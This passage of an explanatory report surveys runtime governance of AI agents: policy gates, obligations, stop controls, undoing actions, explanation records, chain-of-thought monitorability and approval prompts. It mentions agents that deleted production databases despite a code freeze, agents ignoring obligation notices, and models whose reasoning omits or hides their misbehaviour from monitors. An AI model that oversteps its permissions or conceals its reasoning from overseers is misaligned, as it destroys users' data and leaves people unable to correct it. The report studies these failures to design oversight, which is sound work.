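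Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight arguably in line with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. That article requires people to be able to intervene while a system is in use, so their argument depends heavily on the escalation triggers, which work only as well as developers can translate them into software. A developer can turn "refund no more than €200" into a check that runs before every payment, but "be patient with fraud victims" is harder to implement because the software must first identify the victims.

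## Rules enforced at each action: deontic policies

Besides fixed limits such as a refund cap, most organisations have rules with exceptions, rules that contradict each other, and rules that require a follow-up action, such as telling a customer within a day that her bank details have changed. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* presents AgenticRei, a prototype that uses an older policy language, Rei, to apply such rules from outside the model to each action the agent takes.

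### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Deontic logic is the logic of what someone may, must and must not do. Rei has four kinds of rule. A permission allows an action, a prohibition forbids it, an obligation requires it, and a dispensation releases the agent from an obligation.

Ordinary access control covers the first two. When an employee tries to open a file, the system checks whether she is allowed to and answers yes or no. An obligation has to be tracked after that decision. Suppose the online shop lets its agent change a customer's bank details, provided that the agent notifies her within a day so that she can object if an impostor requested the change. When the change is made, the system can't yet check whether the agent has met this obligation, because the agent still has a day to send the notice. Some component has to record the obligation, track the deadline, decide what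 counts as proof of the notice, and respond if none arrives.

Two widely used policy languages, Rego and Cedar, have no construct for attaching a duty to a permission. A policy author can write a separate rule that checks for an earlier log entry, but has to link the two rules by hand. AgenticRei provides such a construct. In the paper's example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must notify the head of information security. When the policy engine permits the installation, AgenticRei registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

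This guarantees that the duty exists, but not that the agent fulfils it. The agent learns of the duty from text added to the result of its action, and it can ignore that text like any other instruction. If a notice has fixed wording, the shop would do better to have ordinary software send it as part of the change. AgenticRei's developers are working on automating more of this.

### One decision, step by step

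The paper's simplest policy forbids any agent to delete a user record. The prohibition takes four lines in Rei:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `demo:Proh_DeleteUser a deontic:Prohibition ;` | This rule is a prohibition, and this is its name |
| `deontic:actor demo:AnyActor ;` | It applies to every agent |
| `deontic:action demo:DeleteAction ;` | It concerns deletion |
| `deontic:constraint demo:IsUserRecord .` | It applies if the thing to delete is a user record |

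The policy also denies by default any action that no rule permits, so the engine would block the deletion even without this prohibition. The prohibition changes the outcome only when another rule would permit the deletion.

Suppose a customer closes her account and asks the shop to erase her data, as EU data protection law often entitles her to do. The support agent asks to delete record 4417. The enforcement point intercepts the request before it reaches the database and reduces it to three parts: the actor (the support agent), the action (delete) and the target (record 4417). It also collects any attached credentials, such as a signed approval, and discards those from issuers that are not trusted under the policy.

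These rules are much easier to apply when tools are narrow. A tool called "delete customer" is easy to classify, but Replit's agent could run database commands, and software would have to work out the effect of each one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that even a command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, may do more than read. An agent could also erase a record's contents with an update that blanks every field.

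The engine then looks for matching rules. It uses an ontology, a map of categories that someone has to keep up to date. If the shop has listed loyalty-card records as a kind of user record, the prohibition covers them without anyone rewriting it.

If the shop prohibited all deletion, it could not honour the customer's request, so it could add a permission for deletions that its privacy officer has approved. An approved request then matches both the permission and the prohibition. In Cedar, the prohibition always takes priority, while in other engines the result depends on the order in which the rules are loaded. In Rei, the policy author adds a rule giving this permission priority over the prohibition. The paper uses the same construction for exports of regulated data. Its policy names the authority whose credentials are accepted, so an agent can't export the data with an approval from anyone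 else.

The engine returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit or default-deny. If it permits the deletion, the software carries it out and tells the agent about any obligations. Otherwise the agent gets a message describing the violation. The engine has no separate verdict for escalation. A person takes part by issuing a credential, so the shop would have to build the screen where the privacy officer sees and approves the request.

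AgenticRei records which rule matched, how long the decision took, who issued the credentials, and a digital fingerprint of the policy in force. If someone raised the shop's $200 refund limit in March, an investigator could tell which version of the policy applied to a payment in April. But she could not rerun the decision from this log, because it stores attribute names without their values. The log is also not tamper-evident.

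### Speed and effect

AgenticRei's evaluation is preliminary and measures only speed, not how many violations the rules would prevent or how much legitimate work they would block. On a single machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, including the lookup of any obligation. The query to the rules took less than one millisecond of that. The total is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write its next request. However, the paper doesn't report the number of trials, and the prototype only simulated credential checks, matching issuers' names without verifying signatures.

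A simpler design with prohibitions and preconditions but no obligations has better evidence on both. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules, then tested them on simulated airline and retail customer service. With the rules, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The researchers counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules rather than the generated ones.

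The reduction is large, but the airline baseline depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes, and falls to 36.8% on a looser reading. The airline agent also made only 116 changes with the rules in place, compared with 353 without them, so it acted less often as well as breaking fewer rules. It still completed more of its tasks, probably because the violations had been making tasks fail.

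The system's weak point was writing the rules. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for retail. One policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the model turned it into a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. In a trial with a telecoms policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. When Yu and colleagues tested this rule on old conversations, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

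Rules that block too much attract complaints, but if the model misses a clause, the system fails to enforce it without producing an error message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same point about hand-written rules, since enforcement cannot recover a condition missing from the rules.

Specialists can also make mistakes when writing policies. The deontic paper includes a policy meant to stop a payments agent from making high-value payments without a treasury officer's approval. As printed, its only permission requires that approval for any payment, and everything else is denied by default, so an agent under this policy alone could not pay a $10 invoice without approval.

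### A model that checks the rules itself

A language model can read a policy in plain English, so the policy doesn't have to be translated into code. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) instruct an agent to consult a set of rules before each consequential action and write down its reasoning. The rules come in four layers: global, workflow-specific, agent-specific, and temporary rules for situations such as a supplier's collapse. The agent then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates to a person.

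A test of this approach used a supermarket supply chain with seven rules and four scenarios, each run ten times with different wording. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the check added 0.65 seconds per action on average. When a user tried to steer it to an unverified supplier, the agent usually corrected itself and chose a verified one, whereas a simple block would have left the order unfilled.

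In both errors, the agent found the right rules but drew the wrong conclusion from them. One occurred in the scenario with a $45,000 order, where the rules required human approval above $10,000. A $10,000 limit in the payment tool would prevent that mistake. Bandara and colleagues report that every escalation was justified, but this measure leaves out escalations that should have happened and didn't.

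The paper claims that rules embedded in an agent's reasoning produce more robust compliance than external enforcement. Its experiment does not test this, because no version of the agent had external enforcement. The rules reach the model as text in its prompt, as Lemkin's freeze did. The paper recommends adding a deterministic layer where an application needs certainty.

### Evidence from independent sources

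AgenticRei and the reasoning agent work mainly from the request and the rules. Some rules depend on facts held elsewhere, such as whether a new medicine is safe with the others a patient takes. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes that the agent collect proof of each such fact from an independent source.

The agent first declares what it intends to do, and a central hub gives that intent a unique number and lists the required proofs. To release new software, for instance, the agent needs signed statements from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement carries the number and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse last week's test results. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy, which here requires at least two approvals and no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can't release the software itself or forge the statements, because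 it doesn't hold the keys.

This design would suit deleting a database. The policy could require a signed statement from the backup service that a recent copy exists, that somebody has tested it, and that the agent can't delete it with its own access. PocketOS's backups would have failed the last condition.

A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, so a compromised scanner can sign a false report. A fact can also change between the check and the action, and the hub cannot verify that the agent's declared intent matches what the user wanted. Collecting several statements takes time, so the paper recommends the method for high-stakes actions, not routine ones. It offers a proof of concept with worked examples but no trial.

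### Five primitives and their costs

All these designs assume that the organisation knows which agents it has. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) includes finding them as a first step. Its five components are discovery (which agents exist), identity (proof of which agent is making the request), governance (a decision before the action), attestation (a signed record that outsiders can check) and supply chain (what the agent consists of, and whether that has changed). Without the supply chain check, an agent running on a tampered-with component could still pass all the others.

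The system discovers new actions partly by blocking any undefined action the shop's agent attempts and adding it to a list for an administrator, who can then write a rule. The list stores the names of the action's parameters but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are confidential.

Employees of a company that makes such a system wrote the paper, which describes the system's drawbacks with unusual candour. Every action waits for a network round trip, a policy decision and a durable record. Each agent needs a companion program to obtain its credentials, which has been the largest obstacle to adoption. A governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although most of it can be reused for the next agent. According to the paper, checks within the agent's own program are sufficient for a small, fixed set of actions inside one organisation when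 no outsider needs to be convinced.

Four of the components run in a few private pilots, though the discovery component cannot yet scan for agents that never make a request. The supply-chain component is not yet connected to the decision process. Oswal and Cadeddu present no measured outcomes, so their paper is better evidence for the design and the list of costs than for any claim that the system reduces harm.

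### Stopping an agent

A rule blocks one action, but sometimes a person needs to stop the agent altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises building stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. The five-primitives system does this by checking a kill switch on every request for permission, so an agent that has been switched off loses its permissions at its next action rather than when its credentials expire.

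A full stop is often more than the situation calls for. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose a "containment ladder" with four steps, which could work like this for an agent that maintains customer records:

| Step | What the system does | The customer-records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limits how often the agent uses a tool | It may change ten records an hour |
| Pause | Halts the agent temporarily | It waits while an employee looks at its last changes |
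| Isolate | Cuts off sensitive resources | It loses the customer database but can still search the help pages |
| Kill switch | Shuts the agent down for good | The shop ends the session and finishes the work by hand |

The framework also includes a read-only mode and quarantine for any suspect tool or data source. It calls for organisations to set a maximum time to halt. In its healthcare example, the system must stop unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. No person can react that fast, so software has to recognise the problem. Khan and colleagues describe a plan for testing all this but report no results.

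Where the stop takes effect also matters. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies at least six places: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the hardware and the power supply. After the model is stopped, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. Cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. The connections to tools are usually the best place to start, because further actions have to pass through them. Even so, a stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database, because it was deleted in nine seconds.

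### Undoing what the agent did

The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. How far the effects can be reversed depends on the action. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. One author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 tools as harder to reverse.

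They set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete copy of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must already have the power to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email therefore does not meet the conditions, even if the sender can delete it from the server. In their experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased someone else's later edits. A method that merged the two versions kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

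Some systems avoid the problem by delaying the effect. Chen, Dong and Liu (2026), in *Cordon*, hold outward-facing actions in an outbox until the system has validated the whole task, like the overnight queue for rejection emails. Others run an opposite action afterwards, such as cancelling a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this from a log of tool calls, but if it can't find an opposite action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous, since a tool may lack an opposite action because its effects can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi instead put unknown tools in the least reversible class.

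### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate that decides before each action can enforce some rules exactly and others not at all. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that, for a gate with accurate information, the enforceable rules are those where every violation happens at an identifiable action that the gate can recognise from what has happened so far. A daily limit on transfers to one recipient qualifies, because the gate can keep a running total and block any payment that would exceed the limit. A ban on sending messages after a customer withdraws consent also qualifies.

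A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." The agent hasn't broken the rule when it pays, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was about to confirm. A deadline helps people notice a missing confirmation, but the gate still can't prevent the violation because there is no action to block. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states the general limit that a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls and can decide only on information it observes. AgenticRei can therefore track obligations but can't guarantee that they are met.

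An organisation can sometimes turn an obligation that follows an action into a precondition for it. If the shop requires the notice before the agent changes the bank details, the gate can block the change until the notice has gone out. This doesn't work for duties that depend on the action's result, such as reporting what a payment achieved.

Richer rule languages also make policies harder to check in advance. Ray shows that no program can always determine whether a policy forbids anything if its rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. A program can always do so if the counters only go up and the rules meet some further restrictions. Spending limits and withdrawn consent can be expressed within those restrictions, so an organisation loses little by accepting them.

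The rule's terms must also be observable. Software can read an amount or a recipient, but another model usually has to judge whether an email contains personal information, and it is sometimes wrong. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate based on such a judge cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It did so by stopping 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

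*Sapien* (2026) uses a model's judgement more cautiously. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document and email it to Alice, fixed rules ensure that the agent sends one email and only to her. A model then judges only whether the email faithfully summarises the document. It can block the email but can't loosen the fixed rules, so a mistaken approval does limited damage.

The rule "Do not mislead customers" is hard to enforce with either method. A gate would need information about what is true, what the customer already believes and what she will conclude. If the agent says "Your refund is on its way" without having requested one, software can detect the error by checking the payment system. But "Most customers prefer store credit" might be true and still lead her to think that she can't have cash. A gate on tool calls may not check such statements at all. Yu and colleagues, for example,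 exclude what an agent says from the scope of theirs. The shop can enforce parts of the rule, for instance by having software write refund confirmations from payment data. For the rest, people need to read samples of conversations and take complaints seriously.

### When the checks fail

AgenticRei denies an action whenever it fails internally, including when it times out. Denial is safe when the action is a deletion, but it means that an outage of the policy engine also stops every agent that depends on it. An engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the engine a single point of failure and considers blocking the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also uses blocking as the default for robots but warns that it may itself cause failures in time-critical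 operations.

Some products instead let an action run by default when the policy service doesn't answer. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) ships with this setting, called "open_with_alert", which also records the gap. Its documentation recommends "closed", which refuses the action, wherever the system enforces rules. Unless a customer changes the setting, the system enforces rules only while the policy service is working. Each agent role has its own setting, so the shop could let order lookups continue during an outage and refuse refunds and deletions.

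A check can also fail without anyone noticing. The component of Oswal and Cadeddu's system that was supposed to verify the signed records verified nothing for fifty days, but kept reporting that it was ready because there were no errors. A gate could fail in the same way, so the shop should regularly send it a request that it must refuse, such as deleting a dummy customer's record, and raise an alarm if the record disappears.

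## Explaining what an agent did

An enforcement point can record that it allowed a payment and which rule applied, but if the payment was a mistake, someone still has to find out how the agent came to request it. Suppose a travel company's agent books a trip from Dublin to Lisbon for a customer, Mr Byrne. He asks for 12 to 16 March, then writes that he will fly out on the 13th instead. The agent books the flight for the 13th and a non-refundable hotel room from the 12th. Every tool worked and both payments were within the company's limits, but Mr Byrne has paid €120 for the night before he arrives.

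### Scoring the inputs to one prediction

Researchers developed many established AI explanation methods for systems that make a single prediction. Feature attribution methods, for example, score how much each input contributed to that prediction.

Suppose a program estimates the probability that a job advert is for an IT job. The estimate is 70% if the advert contains the word "software", 40% if it contains "engineer", 80% if it contains both and 20% if it contains neither. Adding "software" raises the estimate by 50 points if it is added first, and by 40 points if "engineer" is already there. The score for "software" is the average, 45 points. By the same method, "engineer" scores 15, and the two scores add up to the full 60-point rise from 20% to 80%. SHAP, a widely used method, extends this averaging to any number of inputs. Another method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the advert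 and fits a simple model to how the predictions change.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on real job adverts before turning to agents. The explanations looked sensible, with "software" pushing predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushing them away. The researchers then altered the adverts slightly and measured how closely the new ranking of important words matched the original, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The explanations scored 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

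These scores measure stability, which is a weaker property than faithfulness because a method that always produced the same wrong ranking would score 1. The better score also came from a model simple enough for an analyst to read each word's weight directly. Language models are neural networks too, and much larger than the one that scored 0.61.

Another problem with attribution is that an investigator must already know which step to examine. For Mr Byrne's trip, scores for the agent's hotel request might usefully show that "12 March" in his first message had a strong influence. They wouldn't explain why his correction had so little influence, since the cause might be a failed memory update several steps earlier. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that scores for single steps can help if the analyst also knows which other actions were available and what information the agent had stored, and can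 combine the scores into an account of the whole run.

### Diagnosing failures from the trace

The alternative is to start from the trace and look for the point where the run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues tried this on two sets of tasks. An agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights, and a browser agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks that involved gathering information from websites. Another model, GPT-5, then read each trace, without being told whether the task had succeeded, and marked six kinds of violation. These were the results for the airline tasks:

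| Violation | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions did not fit the customer's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Agent did not notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Agent lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Invalid use of a tool | 32% | 45% |
| Poor choice of tool | 26% | 29% |
| Departure from the plan | 21% | 13% |

Losing track of the state means failing to keep facts consistent from step to step, as happened with Mr Byrne's dates. This mistake was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent completed 38% of tasks when it made this mistake and 74% when it didn't.

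Invalid tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agent made minor errors while attempting something complicated and then recovered. A company that judged its agents by their total number of violations could therefore prefer a worse agent.

These findings rest on few runs. The paper reports 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but its percentages match 31 successes and 19 failures. With the latter counts, the agent lost track of the state in ten failed runs, and if GPT-5 had mislabeled three of them, the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.9. The browser agent succeeded in only two of its 33 runs. Poor tool choice appeared in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper calls such mistakes "hard blockers". But 15 runs chosen at random from the 33 would include neither success 29% of the time.

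The researchers also compared traces with attribution on the same airline runs. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no labels, one per violation, trained a simple model to predict success from the labels, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP identified the violations most closely associated with failure across all the runs. It did not show where any particular run had failed, which was almost inevitable because the labels contain no information about individual steps. The researchers did not apply SHAP to the agent's own inputs, so the experiment doesn't test how well attribution would explain a single decision. They also don't report comparing GPT-5's diagnoses with faults that people had identified.

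The case for traces therefore depends more on logic than on these experiments. Anyone with the trace can find the wrong date in the hotel request and compare it with the flight. The experiments add a reason to check early on whether the agent lost track of something.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

A full trace can be too long for most people to use. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by a team that overlaps with Chaduvula's, proposed a standard bundle of evidence called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has six parts, which could look like this for Mr Byrne's trip:

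| Part | Entry for this run |
|---|---|
| Plan summary | Find a flight; book a hotel for the nights in Lisbon; stay under €800. Rejected: a €180 flight without a checked bag |
| Evidence references | Reference numbers and digital fingerprints for both of the customer's messages and for the flight and hotel offers |
| Tool inputs, outputs and errors | Flight search, 12 March: three offers. Flight search, 13 March: two offers. Flight booking, 13 March, €210: confirmed. Hotel search, 12–16 March: eight offers. Hotel booking, 12–16 March, €480: confirmed. No errors |
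| Policy and fairness indicators | €800 limit: met. Customer's approval for non-refundable bookings: given at 10:41. Fairness: not measurable from one run |
| Signatures and times | Signed by the agent's software and the travel company; 10:31 to 10:42 |
| Resource use | Nine calls to the model; energy not measured |

An employee who compares the flight and hotel dates in the third row will find the mistake within a minute. The policy indicators will not help her, because the company has no rule that the dates must match.

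Chaduvula and colleagues use a looser version of the packet with three components: the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of whether it is reliable. The signs of reliability are a useful addition, and for this run they could include the result of running the task again and a warning that the agent had lost track of the state.

Raza and colleagues also sketch an automatic gate that checks each packet before the system releases a decision. The gate verifies the signatures, confirms that the packet matches the trace, and tests whether the trace agrees closely enough with the plan. It also checks that any differences between groups of people stay within a limit. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and rolls the decision back.

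This gate would have helped Mr Byrne only if it checked the dates, because the agent carried out the planned steps in the planned order. The check would also have had to run before the hotel payment, because the company can't roll back a non-refundable booking. Judging fairness requires different evidence. The survey's sample packet includes figures for gender and age, but a company could calculate these only by comparing many customers' runs. Raza and colleagues leave testing the packet to future work.

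### What the customer, the operator and the auditor need

Mr Byrne needs a short explanation and a remedy. The company could write: "We booked your hotel from 12 March although you had moved your flight to the 13th. This was our mistake, and you can claim back €120 here." The table above would give him details he hasn't asked for.

Mr Byrne might reply by asking whether he had approved the booking himself. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats an explanation as a conversation in which the recipient decides whether the explanation is sufficient. It applies the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs but no more. To answer him truthfully, the company would have to know what the approval request showed. If it showed the hotel's name and price but no dates,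 his click at 10:41 did not mean he accepted the extra night. The packet should therefore include the wording of the request as well as the time of the approval.

The travel company, as the operator, has to stop the mistake from happening again. Its engineers need the full trace, the versions of the model and instructions in use, and a way to repeat the task. If the agent uses the old date in six of twenty repeat runs, they have a recurring fault to fix. One solution would be to have the hotel tool take its dates from the confirmed flight, so the agent doesn't have to remember them.

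An auditor is less interested in this trip. She needs to establish whether the record is complete and unaltered, which spending rules applied that day, and whether the approval came from the customer. Then she might search other bookings for flights and hotels whose dates don't match. She also needs to be able to reproduce her findings, because the company may dispute them.

Raza and colleagues list regulators and affected third parties as further audiences. A regulator might want reports of incidents across the company, while third parties need information about the system's overall effects and a way to seek redress. They recommend producing all these accounts from one underlying record, which makes it harder for the company to give the customer and the auditor conflicting accounts.

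A simple account of what an agent did can mislead, just as a short approval request can. Khan and colleagues list "false legibility" among the risks of a healthcare agent. In their example, the justification for rejecting a treatment is so simple that it misleads both the clinician and the patient. The travel company could reduce this risk by having ordinary software fill in the dates and amounts, as the shop could for its refund confirmations.

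Not everyone should see everything in an agent's records. Mr Byrne's messages, for example, might mention that he is travelling for medical treatment. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of thirty experts, warns that the logs that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. It suggests layered records with access based on a person's role. The paper's test is whether each audience can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The auditor could check the dates, amounts and approvals with the messages hidden, and ask to see a message only if someone disputes the request it contains.

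### Chain of thought as an explanation

The trace shows that the agent searched for a hotel from the wrong date, but it may not show why. The model's chain of thought may help explain the error, but only if it reflects what produced the search request. If it does, and the model wrote "The hotel should cover the full stay, 12 to 16 March" just before the search, the agent was probably no longer using the corrected date by then.

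Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions for models. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. The models' written reasoning often left it out. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the method is still useful because it doesn't require looking inside the model. The travel company could move one hotel to the top of the search results and see whether the agent chooses it more often. If it does, and its reasoning mentions only the hotel's location, the reasoning has left out the effect of the hotel's position in the results.

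Such tests catch particular omissions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly without fully interpreting a model's internal computation, which is not yet possible. They instead measured two properties of the written reasoning. Legibility is whether the user can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. Another language model scores each property from 0 to 4.

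The researchers checked the scoring by damaging good examples. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing steps significantly reduced coverage, while legibility often stayed high. They then tested five models on hard problems in areas such as science and mathematics. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

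The results are encouraging for difficult problems but apply less well to accidents. The researchers included only tasks that the models solved correctly, so that confused reasoning on failed tasks would not distort the scores. They also chose problems hard enough to require written reasoning, because on easy ones the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but they exclude Mr Byrne's case, because booking a hotel is easy and the agent got it wrong. Emmons and colleagues also did not test models that were trying to deceive a reader, and they recommend separate stress tests for that.

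Written reasoning has since become less dependable as evidence. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues studied two indirect measures of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect things like misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. One is how well the model performs without writing any reasoning, since a model that doesn't need the text may leave nothing to read. The other is how well it can control its written reasoning, since a model with good control could hide something.

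The first measure rises with some changes to models' design and as models get better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn in their initial training. The second can rise with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The evidence on control is less settled. Earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it.

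The decline also shows in released models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

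Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. Reasoning that helps predict an output may still leave out part of its cause, so the training makes the reasoning better evidence but not necessarily a full explanation.

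### Requiring reasoning or requiring records

A law could require companies to explain an agent's reasoning, or only to keep verifiable records of what the agent did and who authorised it.

Records alone don't always show why an agent made a mistake. The agent may have used the old date because its memory failed to update, or because a hotel's web page advertised a discount for stays from the 12th. The trace would contain the page but not show whether it influenced the agent. The company would fix these faults differently, and the agent's reasoning may show which one occurred. Reasoning can also help prevent harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. People with a legal right to an explanation may also need more than a list of tool calls.

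A requirement might also encourage developers to keep reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, warned that this source of evidence may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. When safety researchers raised concerns about Astra, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the position paper. If a co-author's own company can release a less monitorable model a year later, voluntary commitments are probably not enough. Winter (2026) maintains in *Suspicious Minds* that capability must not advance at the expense of scrutability.

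The main objection is that the requirement is unenforceable, because an inspector would have no reliable way to tell a faithful explanation of a model's reasoning from an invented one.

Many companies also can't supply the reasoning because they never receive it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed AI companies' documentation, found that OpenAI gives outside developers summaries of its models' reasoning but withholds the original text. Some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. The travel company could give an auditor a summary, but a model would have written it, and the auditor couldn't see the original text.

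A badly designed requirement could even make an agent's reasoning less reliable as evidence. One of the three models that Bakker and Anwar repaired had become harder to monitor because its training penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged. If regulators fined companies whenever an agent's reasoning looked suspicious, developers would have a similar incentive to train models to write reasoning that looks more innocent.

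Records of actions and authority avoid most of these problems. An auditor can compare the hotel's booking system with the company's record of the request, and confirm the approval with Mr Byrne, without having to trust the model. However, such records are poor evidence of what an agent failed to do. If a refundable room was available and the agent never searched for one, nothing in the trace will draw attention to the omission.

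Good records also don't give anyone a remedy by themselves. Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations and logs work as compliance mechanisms only if they are faithful, suit their audience, and connect to specific duties, rights and powers to intervene.

Sato proposes combining the two approaches in an Internet-Draft, a document that individuals can submit for discussion and that has no official standing as a standard. Before each action runs, the agent would have to declare what it believes it is doing, on what basis and with what confidence, and the system would store this declaration in a tamper-evident log. In Sato's own interpretation, this provides a technical basis for complying with the logging rules in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act.

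The declaration is still model-generated text, so it may be as unfaithful as a chain of thought. But the agent can't adapt it to a later complaint, and software can compare it with the action. If the agent declared "hotel for the nights of 13, 14 and 15 March" and then requested a room from the 12th, a simple check could block the payment. If it declared the same wrong dates, the check would pass, but the company would at least know that the error came before the request.

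On balance, the law should require every company whose agents can cause significant harm to keep records of actions and authority, because outsiders can check them. The agent's written reasoning is better treated as a lead to test. If it suggests that the old date caused the error, the engineers can remove that date from the first message and repeat the task twenty times. If the error disappears, they have good evidence of the cause, even if the original reasoning was not faithful.

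Model developers should bear most of the duties concerning the reasoning itself, because they can see the full text and decide how to train for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each that developers could disclose. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. A travel company could use such disclosures to choose a model, and would know before an accident how much the reasoning was likely to help.

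## Approval prompts in coding agents

An approval prompt gives a person the chance to prevent an agent's mistake, rather than trace it afterward through records and explanations. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, because software developers adopted agents early and answer such prompts throughout the day. The evidence is discouraging, with 86% of testers in a 2026 experiment approving a clearly dangerous command.

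### How CodeBuddy asks for approval

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, to repair the web page where customers request refunds. IMDA describes the default settings, under which her approval lasts longer for some actions than for others:

| Action | Approval needed? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No | |
| Editing files | Yes | Until the session ends |
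| Running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Yes | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetching something from the internet | Yes | Not specified |
| Using an external tool | Depends on rules that allow it, deny it or require a prompt | Depends on the rules; a newly connected tool server also needs a trust check |

Approval lasts longest for shell commands, the most powerful kind of action. A developer can usually undo a file edit, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code, but a shell command can delete a folder or send its contents to another computer. The longer approval is probably for convenience, since a developer may run the same test command fifty times a day and would soon stop reading the prompt if it appeared every time.

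A permanent approval can also cover more than the user has read. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, selecting "Yes, don't ask again" saves the most stable opening part of the command. Later commands that begin the same way can run without a prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code has a better rule. Its documentation says it offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the user would be allowing.

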